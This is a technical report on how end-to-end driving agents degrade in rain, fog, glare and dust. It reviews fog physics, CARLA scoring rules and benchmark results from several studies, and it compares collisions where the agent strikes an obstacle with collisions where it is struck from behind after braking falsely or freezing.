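# Rain, fog and end-to-end driving agents: failures in low visibility and the risk of being hit from behind

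## What is an end-to-end driving agent, and what do rain and fog do to its cameras?

An end-to-end driving agent is a neural network that turns sensor input, mostly camera images, directly into a planned path or into steering and speed. ALVINN, a neural network that predates modern deep learning, mapped pictures of the road to steering commands. In 2016, PilotNet, a network that had learned from human drivers, steered a real car.

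Bad weather is a particular problem for these agents because they rely mostly on camera images. Rain, fog, dust and glare remove information from those images. As a result, an agent may keep driving towards a stopped car that is barely visible, or it may slow down or even stop where the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

### Pipelines and end-to-end agents

Self-driving software has traditionally been a pipeline of modules. A perception module finds cars, people and lane lines in the image. A prediction module estimates where the cars and people will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. Engineers build and tune each module separately. According to *Addressing the Fundamental Barriers towards End-to-End Driving in Simulation* (Nguyen, 2025), this separation lets people read what passes between the modules, debug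 one module at a time, and put safety monitors between them.

The drawback is that errors pass from one stage to the next. If perception misses a car in fog, prediction has nothing to forecast and the planner plans as if the car were not there. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers tune perception to score well at detecting objects, which is only weakly related to driving well, and that the summary sent to the planner may leave out information from the original image. For example, a detector given a faint grey shape in fog reports either a car or nothing, and the planner gets no indication that the decision was borderline.

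An end-to-end agent has no such hand-built interfaces. Training adjusts the whole network at once to improve the final driving output, so in principle a faint shape in the camera image can still influence the plan. Some agents output steering and throttle, but more often they output a series of waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a simple controller steers and brakes to follow them.

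The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely, though. Guan and colleagues point out that many current agents keep internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene or a list of detected objects, and count as end-to-end because training adjusts all of it to improve the plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls such designs "modular end-to-end". If an agent with an object list fails in fog, an engineer can check whether the car ahead was on the list, which isn't possible with a network that turns images directly into steering.

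### Learning by copying an expert

Most of these agents learn by imitation. An expert, meaning a human or a rule-based program that already drives well, produces recordings. Each recording is a long series of pairs: what the sensors registered at one moment, and what the expert did. Training then looks for the network weights θ that minimise

Σₜ loss(π_θ(oₜ), aₜ),

where oₜ is the observation at moment t, aₜ is the expert's action, π_θ is the network, and the loss measures how far apart two actions are (the metres between two sets of waypoints, say). Researchers call this behaviour cloning.

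That sum has no term for collisions or weather. Training this way teaches an agent to slow down in fog only if the recordings include fog and the expert slowed down in it.

The sum also counts any departure from the expert's choice as an error. Guan and colleagues note that fitting a single recorded path penalises valid alternatives and tends to average over them. If half the recorded drivers at a foggy spot braked to 10 metres per second and half held 20, the best single prediction under a squared-error loss would be 15, even though no driver chose that speed.

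In a simulator, the expert is usually a program, because human driving there is expensive to collect. The program reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, information that the camera-based student lacks. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the expert brakes for a pedestrian whom the student's cameras cannot show, or passes another car with a thin margin because it knows that car's speed exactly. The student copies these actions without access to the reasons for them. Fog widens this gap because it obscures the student's camera images but does not affect the expert, which uses no images.

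Copying has another well-known weakness, called covariate shift. The agent learns from situations the expert got into, so once it drifts a little off the expert's path, it meets situations that are rare in its training data, makes a larger error, and drifts further. Fog causes a separate shift, because the image looks unlike the training images even when the car is exactly where the expert would have been. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), which presents a synthetic dataset of foggy driving scenes, makes this point about every learned module that uses the degraded input.

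### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and the driving score

An open-loop test gives the agent images from recorded drives and has it produce a plan at each moment. The tester compares each plan with what the human driver did, typically by measuring the average distance between the two paths. The next image comes from the recording, whatever the agent planned. Such tests are cheap to run, repeatable and use real camera images, but they cannot show whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes. An agent can also score well by using a shortcut that Guan and colleagues describe, in which it relies on the car's own speed and direction and makes little use of the image. For example, if the human driver held a steady speed through fog, an agent that continued as before could score well even with its camera covered.

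In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions move the car and change what it sees next. If the agent misses an obstacle, the car hits it. Closed-loop testing on real roads is expensive, and dangerous early in development, so most published work uses simulators. The standard choice in academic research is CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, traffic and adjustable weather. On its public leaderboard, agents drive fixed routes in conditions that, according to CARLA, include rain, fog and night.

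There are hybrids of the two. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives the agent simulated images that respond to its driving, while all other vehicles follow paths recorded from real traffic. This matters a great deal for collisions from behind, because a replayed car cannot brake or swerve when the agent ahead of it brakes. In a typical closed-loop simulator, an algorithm drives the other cars, so they can react, though only as realistically as the algorithm allows.

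CARLA gives each closed-loop drive a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty is a factor that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as infractions accumulate. Two versions of it are in use. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the factor by a fixed number: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, and 0.70 for running a red light. An agent that finishes its route but hits one car and runs one red light therefore scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

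CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the multiplication with

penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ·nⱼ),

where nⱼ counts the infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for a red light. The same drive now scores 100 / 2.1, or about 48. CARLA made the change in March 2025 because teams had found that they could score higher by halting partway than by finishing, and it advises against comparing scores across the two versions. Nguyen and colleagues still report the 2.0 score.

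Both versions also penalise slowness. CARLA compares the agent's speed with that of nearby traffic each time the agent completes a quarter of the route. In version 2.0, each check can multiply the score by as little as 0.70, so an agent that crawled the whole way without hitting anything could keep only 0.70⁴, or about 24%, of its points. Bench2Drive, a popular set of 220 short CARLA routes, omits the speed rule. The list has a single entry for collisions with other vehicles, regardless of which car hit the other. This report later discusses whether such a score can distinguish sensible caution from harmful caution.

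### Fog: contrast falls with distance

Fog consists of tiny droplets that scatter light. They do two things to a camera image. They scatter away part of the light travelling from an object to the lens, and they scatter light from the sky and surroundings into the lens from all along the line of sight. Meteorologists call this added light airlight. The usual formula for a foggy image, which Panwar and colleagues apply to every pixel, has one term for each effect:

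I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the airlight, d is the distance, and t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through. The coefficient β, in units of "per metre", says how thick the fog is. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A)·t. The difference between the object and the grey behind it shrinks by the factor t, which is why a dark car in fog turns pale before it vanishes. Written as contrast, this is the law that Koschmieder published in 1924:

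C(d) = C₀·exp(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast of the object from close up.

Visibility, V, is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 kilometre, which corresponds to a β of about 0.003 per metre.

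In a thick fog with V = 50 m, β is 3/50 = 0.06 per metre, so a car 25 m ahead keeps exp(−0.06 × 25) = exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast. The table shows the same calculation for the three fog densities in *FogDrive*.

| Distance to object | V ≈ 165 m (β = 0.018) | V = 100 m (β = 0.03) | V = 50 m (β = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 84% | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 64% | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 41% | 22% | 5% |
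| 100 m | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |

The 22% appears again at 50 m in the middle column because an object at half the visibility distance always keeps about 22% of its contrast (the square root of 5%), however thick the fog is. In 50 m visibility, contrast therefore fades gradually with distance, and more than three quarters of it is gone by 25 m. How far ahead the agent must see depends on its stopping distance, which a later section works out.

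The 5% threshold is a convention. According to the World Meteorological Organization's chapter *Measurement of Visibility*, Koschmieder himself proposed 2%, and aviation settled on 5% because a pilot has to pick out runway markings against the ground, which is harder than seeing an object against the sky. With a 2% threshold, the same thick fog would count as 65 m visibility instead of 50 m. Instruments record the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength, which the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes as approximately, but not exactly, visibility by contrast. Neither threshold was set for neural networks, and "visibility 50 m" describes the air, so a given agent may lose track of a car well before that distance or somewhat after it. Low starting contrast makes the car harder to detect. In this fog, a grey car on grey asphalt with C₀ = 0.3 is down to a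 contrast of less than 0.07 at 25 m.

The law also assumes uniform fog and uniform light, and the calculation changes at night. The distance at which a lamp disappears depends on its brightness and the other lights around it, as well as on the fog, so a car's tail lamps and an unlit obstacle disappear at different distances. Droplets can also scatter light back into the camera as a bright veil, a problem that *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes for low-light scenes in particular. The same survey mentions that fog condenses on the lens.

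Fog affects LiDAR and radar differently from cameras. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses that must travel to an object and back, so its signal falls as exp(−2βR) for an object at distance R. In the 50 m fog, a pulse returns from an object 25 m away with 5% of its clear-air strength. Fog barely weakens radar because, as Panwar and colleagues explain, radar's wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far larger than fog droplets, which measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre.

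### Rain: drops, streaks, spray and grip

Unlike fog, rain can't be described by a single coefficient. Most raindrops in view are so far away that each covers less than a pixel. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* that, for a typical driving camera in very heavy rain (50 millimetres an hour), only about 1 drop in 80 is large enough in the image to fill a pixel. Together the distant drops act like thin fog. In the model that Tremblay and colleagues use, the attenuation coefficient grows with the rainfall rate to the power 0.67, so doubling the rainfall rate multiplies the coefficient by about 1.6. According to the WMO chapter, the relation between attenuation and visibility must be applied more carefully in rain, snow or blowing sand than in fog.

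The few raindrops near the camera appear as streaks because they fall while the shutter is open, which is about 30 milliseconds in an example from *GTAV-NightRain* (2022). Each drop acts as a small round lens with a field of view of about 165°, much wider than a normal camera's. Its brightness therefore comes from a wide area of sky, road and lamps, and may depend little on what is behind it.

Rain streaks change from one frame to the next, but a drop that lands on the lens or the windscreen can stay put. It is too close to be in focus and bends the light, so things seen through it look larger, rounder and heavily blurred, as *M2GAN* (2021) describes. Wipers can clear the view of a camera behind the windscreen, but a blade then crosses the image every second or so. Water-repellent coatings and sprays help only in part, so for cameras mounted outside the car, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal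 (2026) fitted nozzles that blow the drops away, as described in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*.

Tyres also throw up spray from wet roads, even after the rain has stopped. According to *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), spray is more frequent than heavy rain or dense fog. It is worst at night, when brake lights shine into it. In *SemanticSpray++*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2024) labelled scenes from RoadSpray, an earlier set of recordings in which a car follows another vehicle along a wet airstrip. In many of the images, the leading vehicle is blurred or hidden by its own spray. The amount of spray depends on speed and the type of vehicle. By the same logic, the agent's own car throws up spray that whoever follows has to look through.

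Wet roads also reflect sunlight. In some of the images that Piroli and colleagues labelled, the reflection overexposes patches of the picture, sometimes right where the vehicle ahead should be. Tremblay and colleagues treat wetness, reflections and gloom as separate from falling rain, and acknowledge that their physics-based method leaves them out. A test that only adds synthetic rain streaks to images of a dry, sunlit street therefore covers only part of the problem.

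Finally, rain reduces grip. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) notes that perception sensors usually do not detect the state of the road surface, although it directly affects the car. Even after a shower has passed and the camera image is sharp, the car will still need more room to stop than the agent learned to allow in training.

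### Glare and dust

The effect of glare depends mainly on brightness rather than distance. A camera sensor can record only a limited range of brightness. When a low sun or an oncoming headlight exceeds that range, the affected pixels turn white and lose all detail. A car 10 m away disappears as completely as one 100 m away if it lies in that part of the image. Glare can also come and go within a second, when the road bends or a lorry blocks the sun, whereas fog rarely changes that quickly.

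Airborne dust is closer to fog. It scatters light, and contrast fades with distance, so the contrast law is a reasonable first approximation. But the law assumes an even medium, and dust often forms clouds with sharp edges, for instance behind a vehicle on a dirt road. A driver can go from clear air to almost no visibility within a few car lengths. Dust also settles on the lens and stays there.

The camera is not broken in any of these cases. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists glare, low sun, condensation, raindrops and fog as environmental causes, and separates them from faults in the strict engineering sense, such as dead pixels or a cracked lens. ISO 26262, the safety standard for malfunctioning car electronics, covers the engineering faults. Weather falls under ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as designed but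 is not good enough for the conditions. An ordinary hardware self-check can therefore pass while the image is nearly useless. Recognising a poor view takes separate software, known as degradation detection.

### Striking and being struck

A striking collision is one in which the agent runs into the vehicle or object ahead. This happens when the agent fails to detect the obstacle, detects it too late, overestimates its distance, or drives too fast for the distance at which obstacles become visible in the image. The contrast law describes the loss of contrast that can lead to all of these errors.

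In the other kind of collision, a following vehicle hits the agent's car from behind. The typical error here is false braking, which means braking or slowing for a hazard that is not there, such as glare, spray or fog that the network treats as solid. Another such error is stopping in a live lane because the image has become unreadable. Guan and colleagues describe a similar tension in fair weather. A planner tuned to match long stretches of recorded driving may respond too slowly when a car cuts in, and one tuned too hard against short-term collisions "may freeze or crawl".

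Perception errors and collisions do not match perfectly. An agent that detects a stopped car late and brakes hard may avoid hitting it but then be hit from behind. An agent that slows down in thick fog because it cannot see far has made no perception error, but it may still surprise the driver behind, who is in the same fog. By day, the contrast law applies to that driver's view of the agent's car just as it does to the agent's view of the road.

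An agent with only forward cameras also has less information about being hit from behind than about hitting something ahead. The risk from behind depends on how closely, how fast and how attentively somebody is following, and its cameras show none of this. Its training may not help either. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt their expert to suit a camera-based student, they had it ignore road users outside the student's camera view, including those behind the car. This is a sensible way to teach an agent to react to what it can see, but an expert that ignores the car behind cannot demonstrate braking more gently because of it.

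## Which mistakes become more common when the image degrades?

When camera images degrade, end-to-end driving agents more often steer unsteadily, lose track of the road's edges, and plan paths that would hit something. It is much less clear whether they also brake for no reason or stop in the road more often, because most tests don't measure either. Most of the evidence comes from recordings with synthetic weather and from the CARLA simulator, plus one set of experiments with a real car.

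### Recorded drives with synthetic weather

Researchers test many agents on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. To study bad weather, they corrupt the recorded images and score the agent's plan for the next three seconds. The position error is the plan's average distance from the human driver's path. The collision rate is the percentage of plans that overlap the recorded position of another road user.

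Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphWorld*, compared four agents this way. One was their own, also called GraphWorld, which extends an earlier agent named SparseDrive. Their average collision rates were:

| Agent | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.36% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| MomAD | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.19% |
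| GraphWorld | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.17% |

SparseDrive's rate in fog is 4.5 times its clean rate, while GraphWorld's roughly doubles. All these rates are small. The tests use 150 held-out drives with about 40 labelled moments each, so 0.08% is about 5 plans out of 6,000 and 0.36% is about 22. GraphWorld's results in rain and fog differ by less than one plan.

Some of the extra collisions occur within the first second of the plan, where SparseDrive's collision rate rises from 0.01% in clean images to 0.14% in fog. A car at 10 metres per second covers 10 m in one second, and by the contrast law an object 10 m away keeps more than half its contrast even when visibility is 50 m. The fading of distant cars is therefore unlikely to explain these collisions. It seems more likely that the unfamiliar look of the whole image disturbs the plan, including the part that concerns nearby road users.

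GraphWorld and MomAD may hold up better because they rely more on the recent past. GraphWorld tracks the recent positions, speeds and headings of its own car and its neighbours, and MomAD uses earlier plans to stabilise each new one. A car that was visible a moment ago can therefore still influence the plan after its image has faded. This is only a plausible explanation, because Song and colleagues tested the contribution of GraphWorld's parts on clean images.

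In the same paper, SparseDrive's collision rate on clean images of turns is 0.40%, slightly higher than its average in synthetic fog. The rate is 1.03% when other vehicles follow deliberately hostile paths.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested six agents at the highest corruption severity, 5. They mainly studied a method that adjusts a network while it drives, but they also measured how badly the agents perform without it. Each cell gives the position error and the collision rate.

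| Agent | Clean | Fog | Snow | Brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m / 1.61% | 5.77 m / 5.38% | 7.69 m / 6.58% | 4.06 m / 2.42% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m / 0.29% | 1.03 m / 0.32% | 1.18 m / 0.97% | 0.98 m / 0.33% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m / 0.07% | 0.63 m / 0.12% | 0.97 m / 0.44% | 0.60 m / 0.12% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m / 0.08% | 0.62 m / 0.12% | 1.03 m / 0.40% | 0.75 m / 0.20% |
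| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m / 0.18% | 0.64 m / 0.36% | 0.64 m / 0.53% | 0.66 m / 0.26% |
| SparseDrive | – | 0.63 m / 0.12% | 0.85 m / 0.49% | 0.82 m / 0.20% |

(SparseDrive's clean cell is empty because Fang and colleagues scored that run differently.)

Snow worsens driving the most, more than tripling UniAD's collision rate and multiplying DistillDrive's by about six. Fog adds less than 10 cm to most agents' position error, although ST-P3, a 2022 design, gets much worse in everything.

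CoIRL-AD shows why position error alone can be misleading. In fog, its plans are on average only 1 cm further from the human driver's path, but its collision rate doubles. In snow, the collision rate triples. A few plans that go wrong near another car barely change an average over thousands of plans.

The two papers disagree about fog. Song and colleagues report a collision rate for SparseDrive of 0.36% in fog and 0.30% in snow, while Fang and colleagues report 0.12% and 0.49%. Fog is therefore the worst condition for this agent in the first paper and the mildest in the second. Part of the reason may be that Fang and colleagues added fog with a general-purpose image library that has no distance information, so the fog cannot thicken with distance as real fog does. Neither ranking should be taken as a ranking of real weather.

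Visibility also changes during a real drive. Fang and colleagues imitated this by strengthening a contrast-reducing filter over ten frames and weakening it over the next ten, which is a bit like driving through a fog bank. DistillDrive's position error rose from 0.63 m in steady fog to 0.82 m with the changing filter, and UniAD's rose from 1.03 m to 1.24 m. This filter differs from the one used for steady fog, so it isn't clear how much of the extra error comes from the change over time.

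Unfamiliar streets can be harder for a driving agent than bad weather. When Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on data from Boston, its position error on clean images was 0.61 m in Boston but between 1.06 and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. In Singapore scenes with close interactions between road users, the agent's collision rate fell from 1.15% to 0.51% when synthetic fog was added. These scenes make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, so a few of the agent's plans could account for the drop.

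### What an agent does when it sees nothing

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the most extreme version of this test in *Bridging Past and Future* by giving their agent, BridgeAD, blank images. Its position error rose from 0.59 m to 2.76 m, and its collision rate rose about 20-fold, from 0.09% to 1.83%.

An error of 2.76 m is surprisingly small for a blind agent. A car moving at 10 metres per second covers 30 m during a three-second plan, so a plan to stand still would be off by 30 m at the end. Many of the recorded cars drive more slowly or stand still, which lowers the average error, but the blind agent probably still has some information about how the car has been moving.

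That idea could come from BridgeAD's design. The agent stores its predictions and plans from the last three frames, about a second and a half, and uses them when making a new plan. It also receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. With no usable image, it can extend what it was already doing. This is an inference from the design, since Zhang and colleagues do not explain the result. If the images are blank from the start of a drive, the stored plans come from blank images too, and the agent can do little more than repeat what was typical in training.

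Simple arithmetic shows what extending the past leads to. Suppose an agent plans to keep its present speed and direction. If the human driver did the same, the position error is zero. If the human braked at a rate a, the error after t seconds is

error = ½·a·t².

After one second of gentle braking at 2 m/s², a car is 1 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. The gap grows to 4 m after two seconds and 9 m after three. The agent does badly whenever the driver had to react to something, and well otherwise.

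Suppose the agent follows another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and the leading car brakes at 4 m/s². The blind agent keeps its speed and hits the leading car after √(2 × 20 / 4), or about 3.2 seconds, at a relative speed of almost 13 m/s. In the recorded test, the three-second plan ends just before that collision, and the next plan starts from the position of the human driver, who has already braked.

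This kind of failure leads the agent to hit the car ahead, but it is unlikely to surprise drivers behind because the agent keeps driving. An agent that stopped in response to the same blank images would avoid hitting the car ahead but risk being hit from behind. BridgeAD's fairly small position error suggests that it mostly doesn't stop.

Zhang and colleagues also removed every camera view except the front one. The position error rose only to 0.68 m, but the collision rate went from 0.09% to 0.22%. A clear front view is therefore not enough to keep this agent's collision rate low, and raindrops or dirt on the side and rear cameras could also raise it.

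Low collision rates on recordings are also weak evidence of how an agent handles emergencies. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that adds dangerous situations to nuScenes scenes, the same version of BridgeAD collided in 76% of runs, or 46% when a separate step corrected its path. These runs had no added weather.

### Work zones in clear weather, fog and storm

Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) designed 76 road-work layouts in CARLA for the closed-loop test in *WZPlanner*, with cones, barrels and barriers that force the car to merge, change lanes or take a detour. Each agent drove every layout on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night, for a total of 228 routes per agent.

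The paper's own agent, BF++, predicts the edges of the lane and the work zone, and a path between them. One version uses only a camera, and the other adds LiDAR. The paper compares BF++ with SimLingo, a camera-based agent about 40 times larger, and TransFuser++, which combines a camera with LiDAR. Both are the public versions, without retraining on work zones. The first four columns give driving scores.

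| Agent | Clear | Fog | Storm | All | Route completed | Perfect routes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ camera + LiDAR | 68.7 | 64.3 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 87.1% | 76 | 47 |
| BF++ camera | 66.3 | 63.8 | 58.4 | 62.8 | 87.5% | 69 | 47 |
| SimLingo | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 74.1% | 87 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 49.4% | 3 | 261 |

Both versions of BF++ lose about eight points between clear weather and storm. The other two agents hardly change, so weather does not seem to affect them.

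What BF++ gets wrong in the storm is fairly clear from its design. The network chooses only the path. A fixed rule sets the speed from a separate LiDAR, even in the camera version, limiting it to

v = √(2 × 2.0 × (d − 3)),

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle ahead, 2.0 m/s² is the planned braking and 3 m is a safety margin. From its top speed of 8.9 metres per second, the car begins to slow about 23 m before an obstacle. In CARLA, weather changes only the camera images, so this rule works as well in a storm as on a clear day. The lost points must therefore come mainly from worse paths.

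Adding LiDAR to the network did not reduce the drop in performance. The version with LiDAR fell by 8.1 points and the camera version by 7.9, although the storm did not affect the LiDAR data. A network with a second sensor does not necessarily rely on it more when the first one degrades.

SimLingo's average score was steady, but in Town10, one of the six towns, its score rose as the weather got worse, from 54.4 in clear weather to 61.2 in fog and 74.7 in the storm. Subtracting Town10's 16 layouts from the total gives the scores for the other 60.

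| Agent and town | Clear | Fog | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, Town10 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 74.7 |
| SimLingo, other five towns | 62.3 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| BF++ camera + LiDAR, Town10 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 59.4 |
| BF++ camera + LiDAR, other five towns | 67.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 |

Outside Town10, SimLingo lost 5.8 points from clear weather to storm, nearly as much as the 6.6 points BF++ lost. SimLingo's overall average stayed flat because its score fell in five towns but rose in Town10.

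The 20-point rise in Town10 is hard to explain. SimLingo had only one collision there in 48 routes, so avoiding collisions cannot account for it. The agent must have completed more of its routes or committed fewer other infractions. Each agent drove each route once, and with 16 layouts a single route that goes from 0 to 100 moves the average by more than six points, so three or four lucky routes would be enough to produce the rise.

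TransFuser++, by contrast, was already failing in clear weather. It completed only three routes perfectly and averaged more than one collision per route, so its results had little room to get worse. In another closed-loop test, Fang and colleagues added severe random pixel noise to the camera images on ten ordinary CARLA routes. TransFuser++ dropped from 73 to 50 points, and the share of its routes with a collision rose from 30% to 70%. SimLingo dropped from 89 to 69 points, and its share of routes with a collision rose from 20% to 40%. Pixel noise isn't weather, but these results show that image quality affects both agents.

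The BF++ results give little support to the idea that some agents cope better with rain and fog because they saw more of both in training. BF++ was trained on images from day, dusk and night, each with no rain, medium rain and heavy rain, so it had seen rain at night but not fog. Yet the LiDAR version lost 8.1 points in the storm and only 4.4 in fog. Training on a condition may still help, but it did not prevent a loss here. It is unclear whether such training helped SimLingo, because the study has no version of it trained without bad weather.

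The weather may also have been too mild a test for such slow driving, though its effect wasn't negligible, since BF++ lost eight points on the same images. If visibility is 100 m, an obstacle keeps half its contrast at 23 m, the distance at which the speed rule of BF++ starts to slow the car. Fog that would be dangerous on a motorway can leave almost everything that matters visible at 32 km/h.

The layout of the road works mattered far more than the weather. When Sahu and colleagues grouped most of the routes by type of layout, the average score of BF++ with LiDAR ranged from 45 to 85 across types, and SimLingo's from 43 to 93. In failures they inspected, the agents left the route before they touched a cone. If some layouts are too hard for an agent and others are easy, whatever the weather, only the few in between can reveal an effect of fog.

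The size of the weather effect is also uncertain. Fog always came with dusk and the storm with night, so darkness may account for part of the loss. When Sahu and colleagues compared two agents on their layouts, BF++ with LiDAR led SimLingo by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to +13.0. Comparing one agent across weather conditions on the same layouts should be more precise, but they give no interval for those differences.

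### Steering a real car with corrupted images

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, corrupted the live camera feed of a Volkswagen Passat while an end-to-end agent steered it. Most of the study's more than 740 runs used recordings, 298 of them offline and 298 on the car's computers. They made 119 runs on the road with corrupted sensor data, and 30 more in a retraining experiment.

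The road was a 450 m stretch of public street with three bends, no lane markings, and parked cars partly blocking the lane. The agent was a small PilotNet-type network trained on 150 drives. It controlled only the steering, while the car held a fixed speed of 20 km/h. The researchers started each filter at its strongest level and lowered it one level after each failure.

| Filter | Highest level completed (of 5) | Failures above that level |
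|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 1 | Erratic steering at the start |
| Frost | 1 | Oversteering at level 2, collision at levels 3 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 2 | Understeering |
| Darkening | 4 | Understeering |
| Smoke | 4 | Erratic steering at the start |
| Raindrops, snow, lightning, changed contrast | 5 | None |

Understeering means the car turned too little in a bend and drifted outwards, while oversteering means it turned too sharply. Erratic steering means the steering commands changed so much from one image to the next that the run could not begin. In collisions, the car hit a stationary obstacle such as a parked car.

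The filters for falling rain and fog were too slow to use in the road tests. The fog filter needed 288 milliseconds per image, while the camera delivered a new image every 33 milliseconds. The road results therefore cover drops on the glass, which the raindrop filter imitates, but not falling rain or fog.

The car sometimes drove poorly even when it completed its route. With raindrops at the strongest level, it strayed 1.1 m from the reference path on average, one of the larger deviations among completed runs. In the lightning run the car also finished, but its steering command changed about three times as much from one image to the next as it did with raindrops.

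Offline results poorly predicted how the agent drove on the road. On recordings, the raindrop filter changed the steering commands far more than a filter that makes the image blocky, with mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.10 respectively. On the road, the agent finished the route with the raindrop filter, but with the blocky filter at full strength it oversteered and failed after 72% of the route.

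One reason is that the average error doesn't account for when errors occur. A single large error in a bend can end a run, while many small ones may cancel out. On the road, each error also changes the next image, and the resulting covariate shift adds to the problem.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the network on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. They drove both versions with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare, a wet road and heavy cloud, three times in each condition. Retraining made the agent more robust to such disturbances without harming its normal driving. Since retraining cannot recover information that a drop or glare has removed from the image, some of the original failures must have occurred because the image looked unfamiliar, even though enough of the road was visible to steer by.

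### From mistakes to collisions

The failures in these tests fall into five groups: missed or late detection, lost lanes, unstable steering, false braking and freezing. The evidence is much stronger for the first three than for the last two.

**Missed or late detection** leads most directly to collisions in which the agent hits something. In a simulated drive with corrupted images, Fang and colleagues' agent slowed later for a crossing pedestrian without their adaptation method than with it. Even brief gaps in detection can be enough to cause a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a conventional pipeline that finds obstacles with LiDAR, and their simplified fog filter made it hit an obstacle at all three strengths. On recordings, the pipeline still made 77% of its normal detections on average with that filter. In other LiDAR runs, nearby vehicles disappeared from the detections for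 a few frames and came back, although the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m.

**Losing the lane** accounts for most of BF++'s errors in the storm, and probably for much of the understeering on the real street, where the agent had to infer the edges of the road from the image. Fang and colleagues show examples of planned paths in severe fog and pixel noise that bend abruptly, ignore the shape of the road or point towards other vehicles. In real recordings of road works, Sahu and colleagues found that predictions were weaker in one sequence, which they attribute mainly to darkness and glare. An agent that loses its lane may hit an obstacle, leave the road or drift into the path of a car beside it.

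Which of these two mistakes is more common depends on the agent as well as the image. NAVSIM, another test based on recordings, simulates each plan for a few seconds without other road users reacting, and scores several mistakes separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Under Fang and colleagues' pixel noise, DiffusionDrive's score for avoiding collisions it would cause fell from 99 to 90, while its score for staying on the drivable area fell by only one point. An agent called LTF lost five points for collisions and almost eight for leaving the drivable area.

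**Unstable steering** is the clearest result of the experiments on the real car, though it may be partly specific to those experiments. That agent turned each image directly into a steering command, so any flicker in the image could affect the steering. In agents that plan waypoints, the controller can smooth out some of the jumps. BF++, for example, averages its steering commands over time. Swerving can take the car into an obstacle or a neighbouring lane, and it makes the car's movements harder for everyone nearby to predict.

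**False braking**, an agent's typical error when it is hit from behind, could hardly have shown up in these tests. The real car held a fixed speed, and BF++ based its speed on LiDAR, which CARLA's weather does not affect. When plans are scored against recorded drives, stopping 2 m short of the human driver's position counts as the same error as stopping 2 m beyond it, so the published averages do not show whether fog makes agents plan too slowly or too fast.

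Bad weather could plausibly cause false braking. In BF++, three LiDAR points in a narrow corridor less than 2.4 m ahead are enough for the speed rule to command a full stop. Real fog, rain and snow can reflect laser pulses from close to the sensor, and Lambertenghi and colleagues include these ghost points in their LiDAR weather filters. A small cluster of them might stop a car unnecessarily on a real road, although this cannot happen in CARLA's storm.

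**Freezing** lowers route completion, but so do other failures. SimLingo completed 74% of its route on average and BF++ about 87%. A run in the work-zone study could end early because the agent stood still for too long, left the route or had a collision, and the published results do not separate these causes by weather. LTF's progress score on NAVSIM fell from 83 to 71 under pixel noise, which could be because the agent hesitated or because it left the road.

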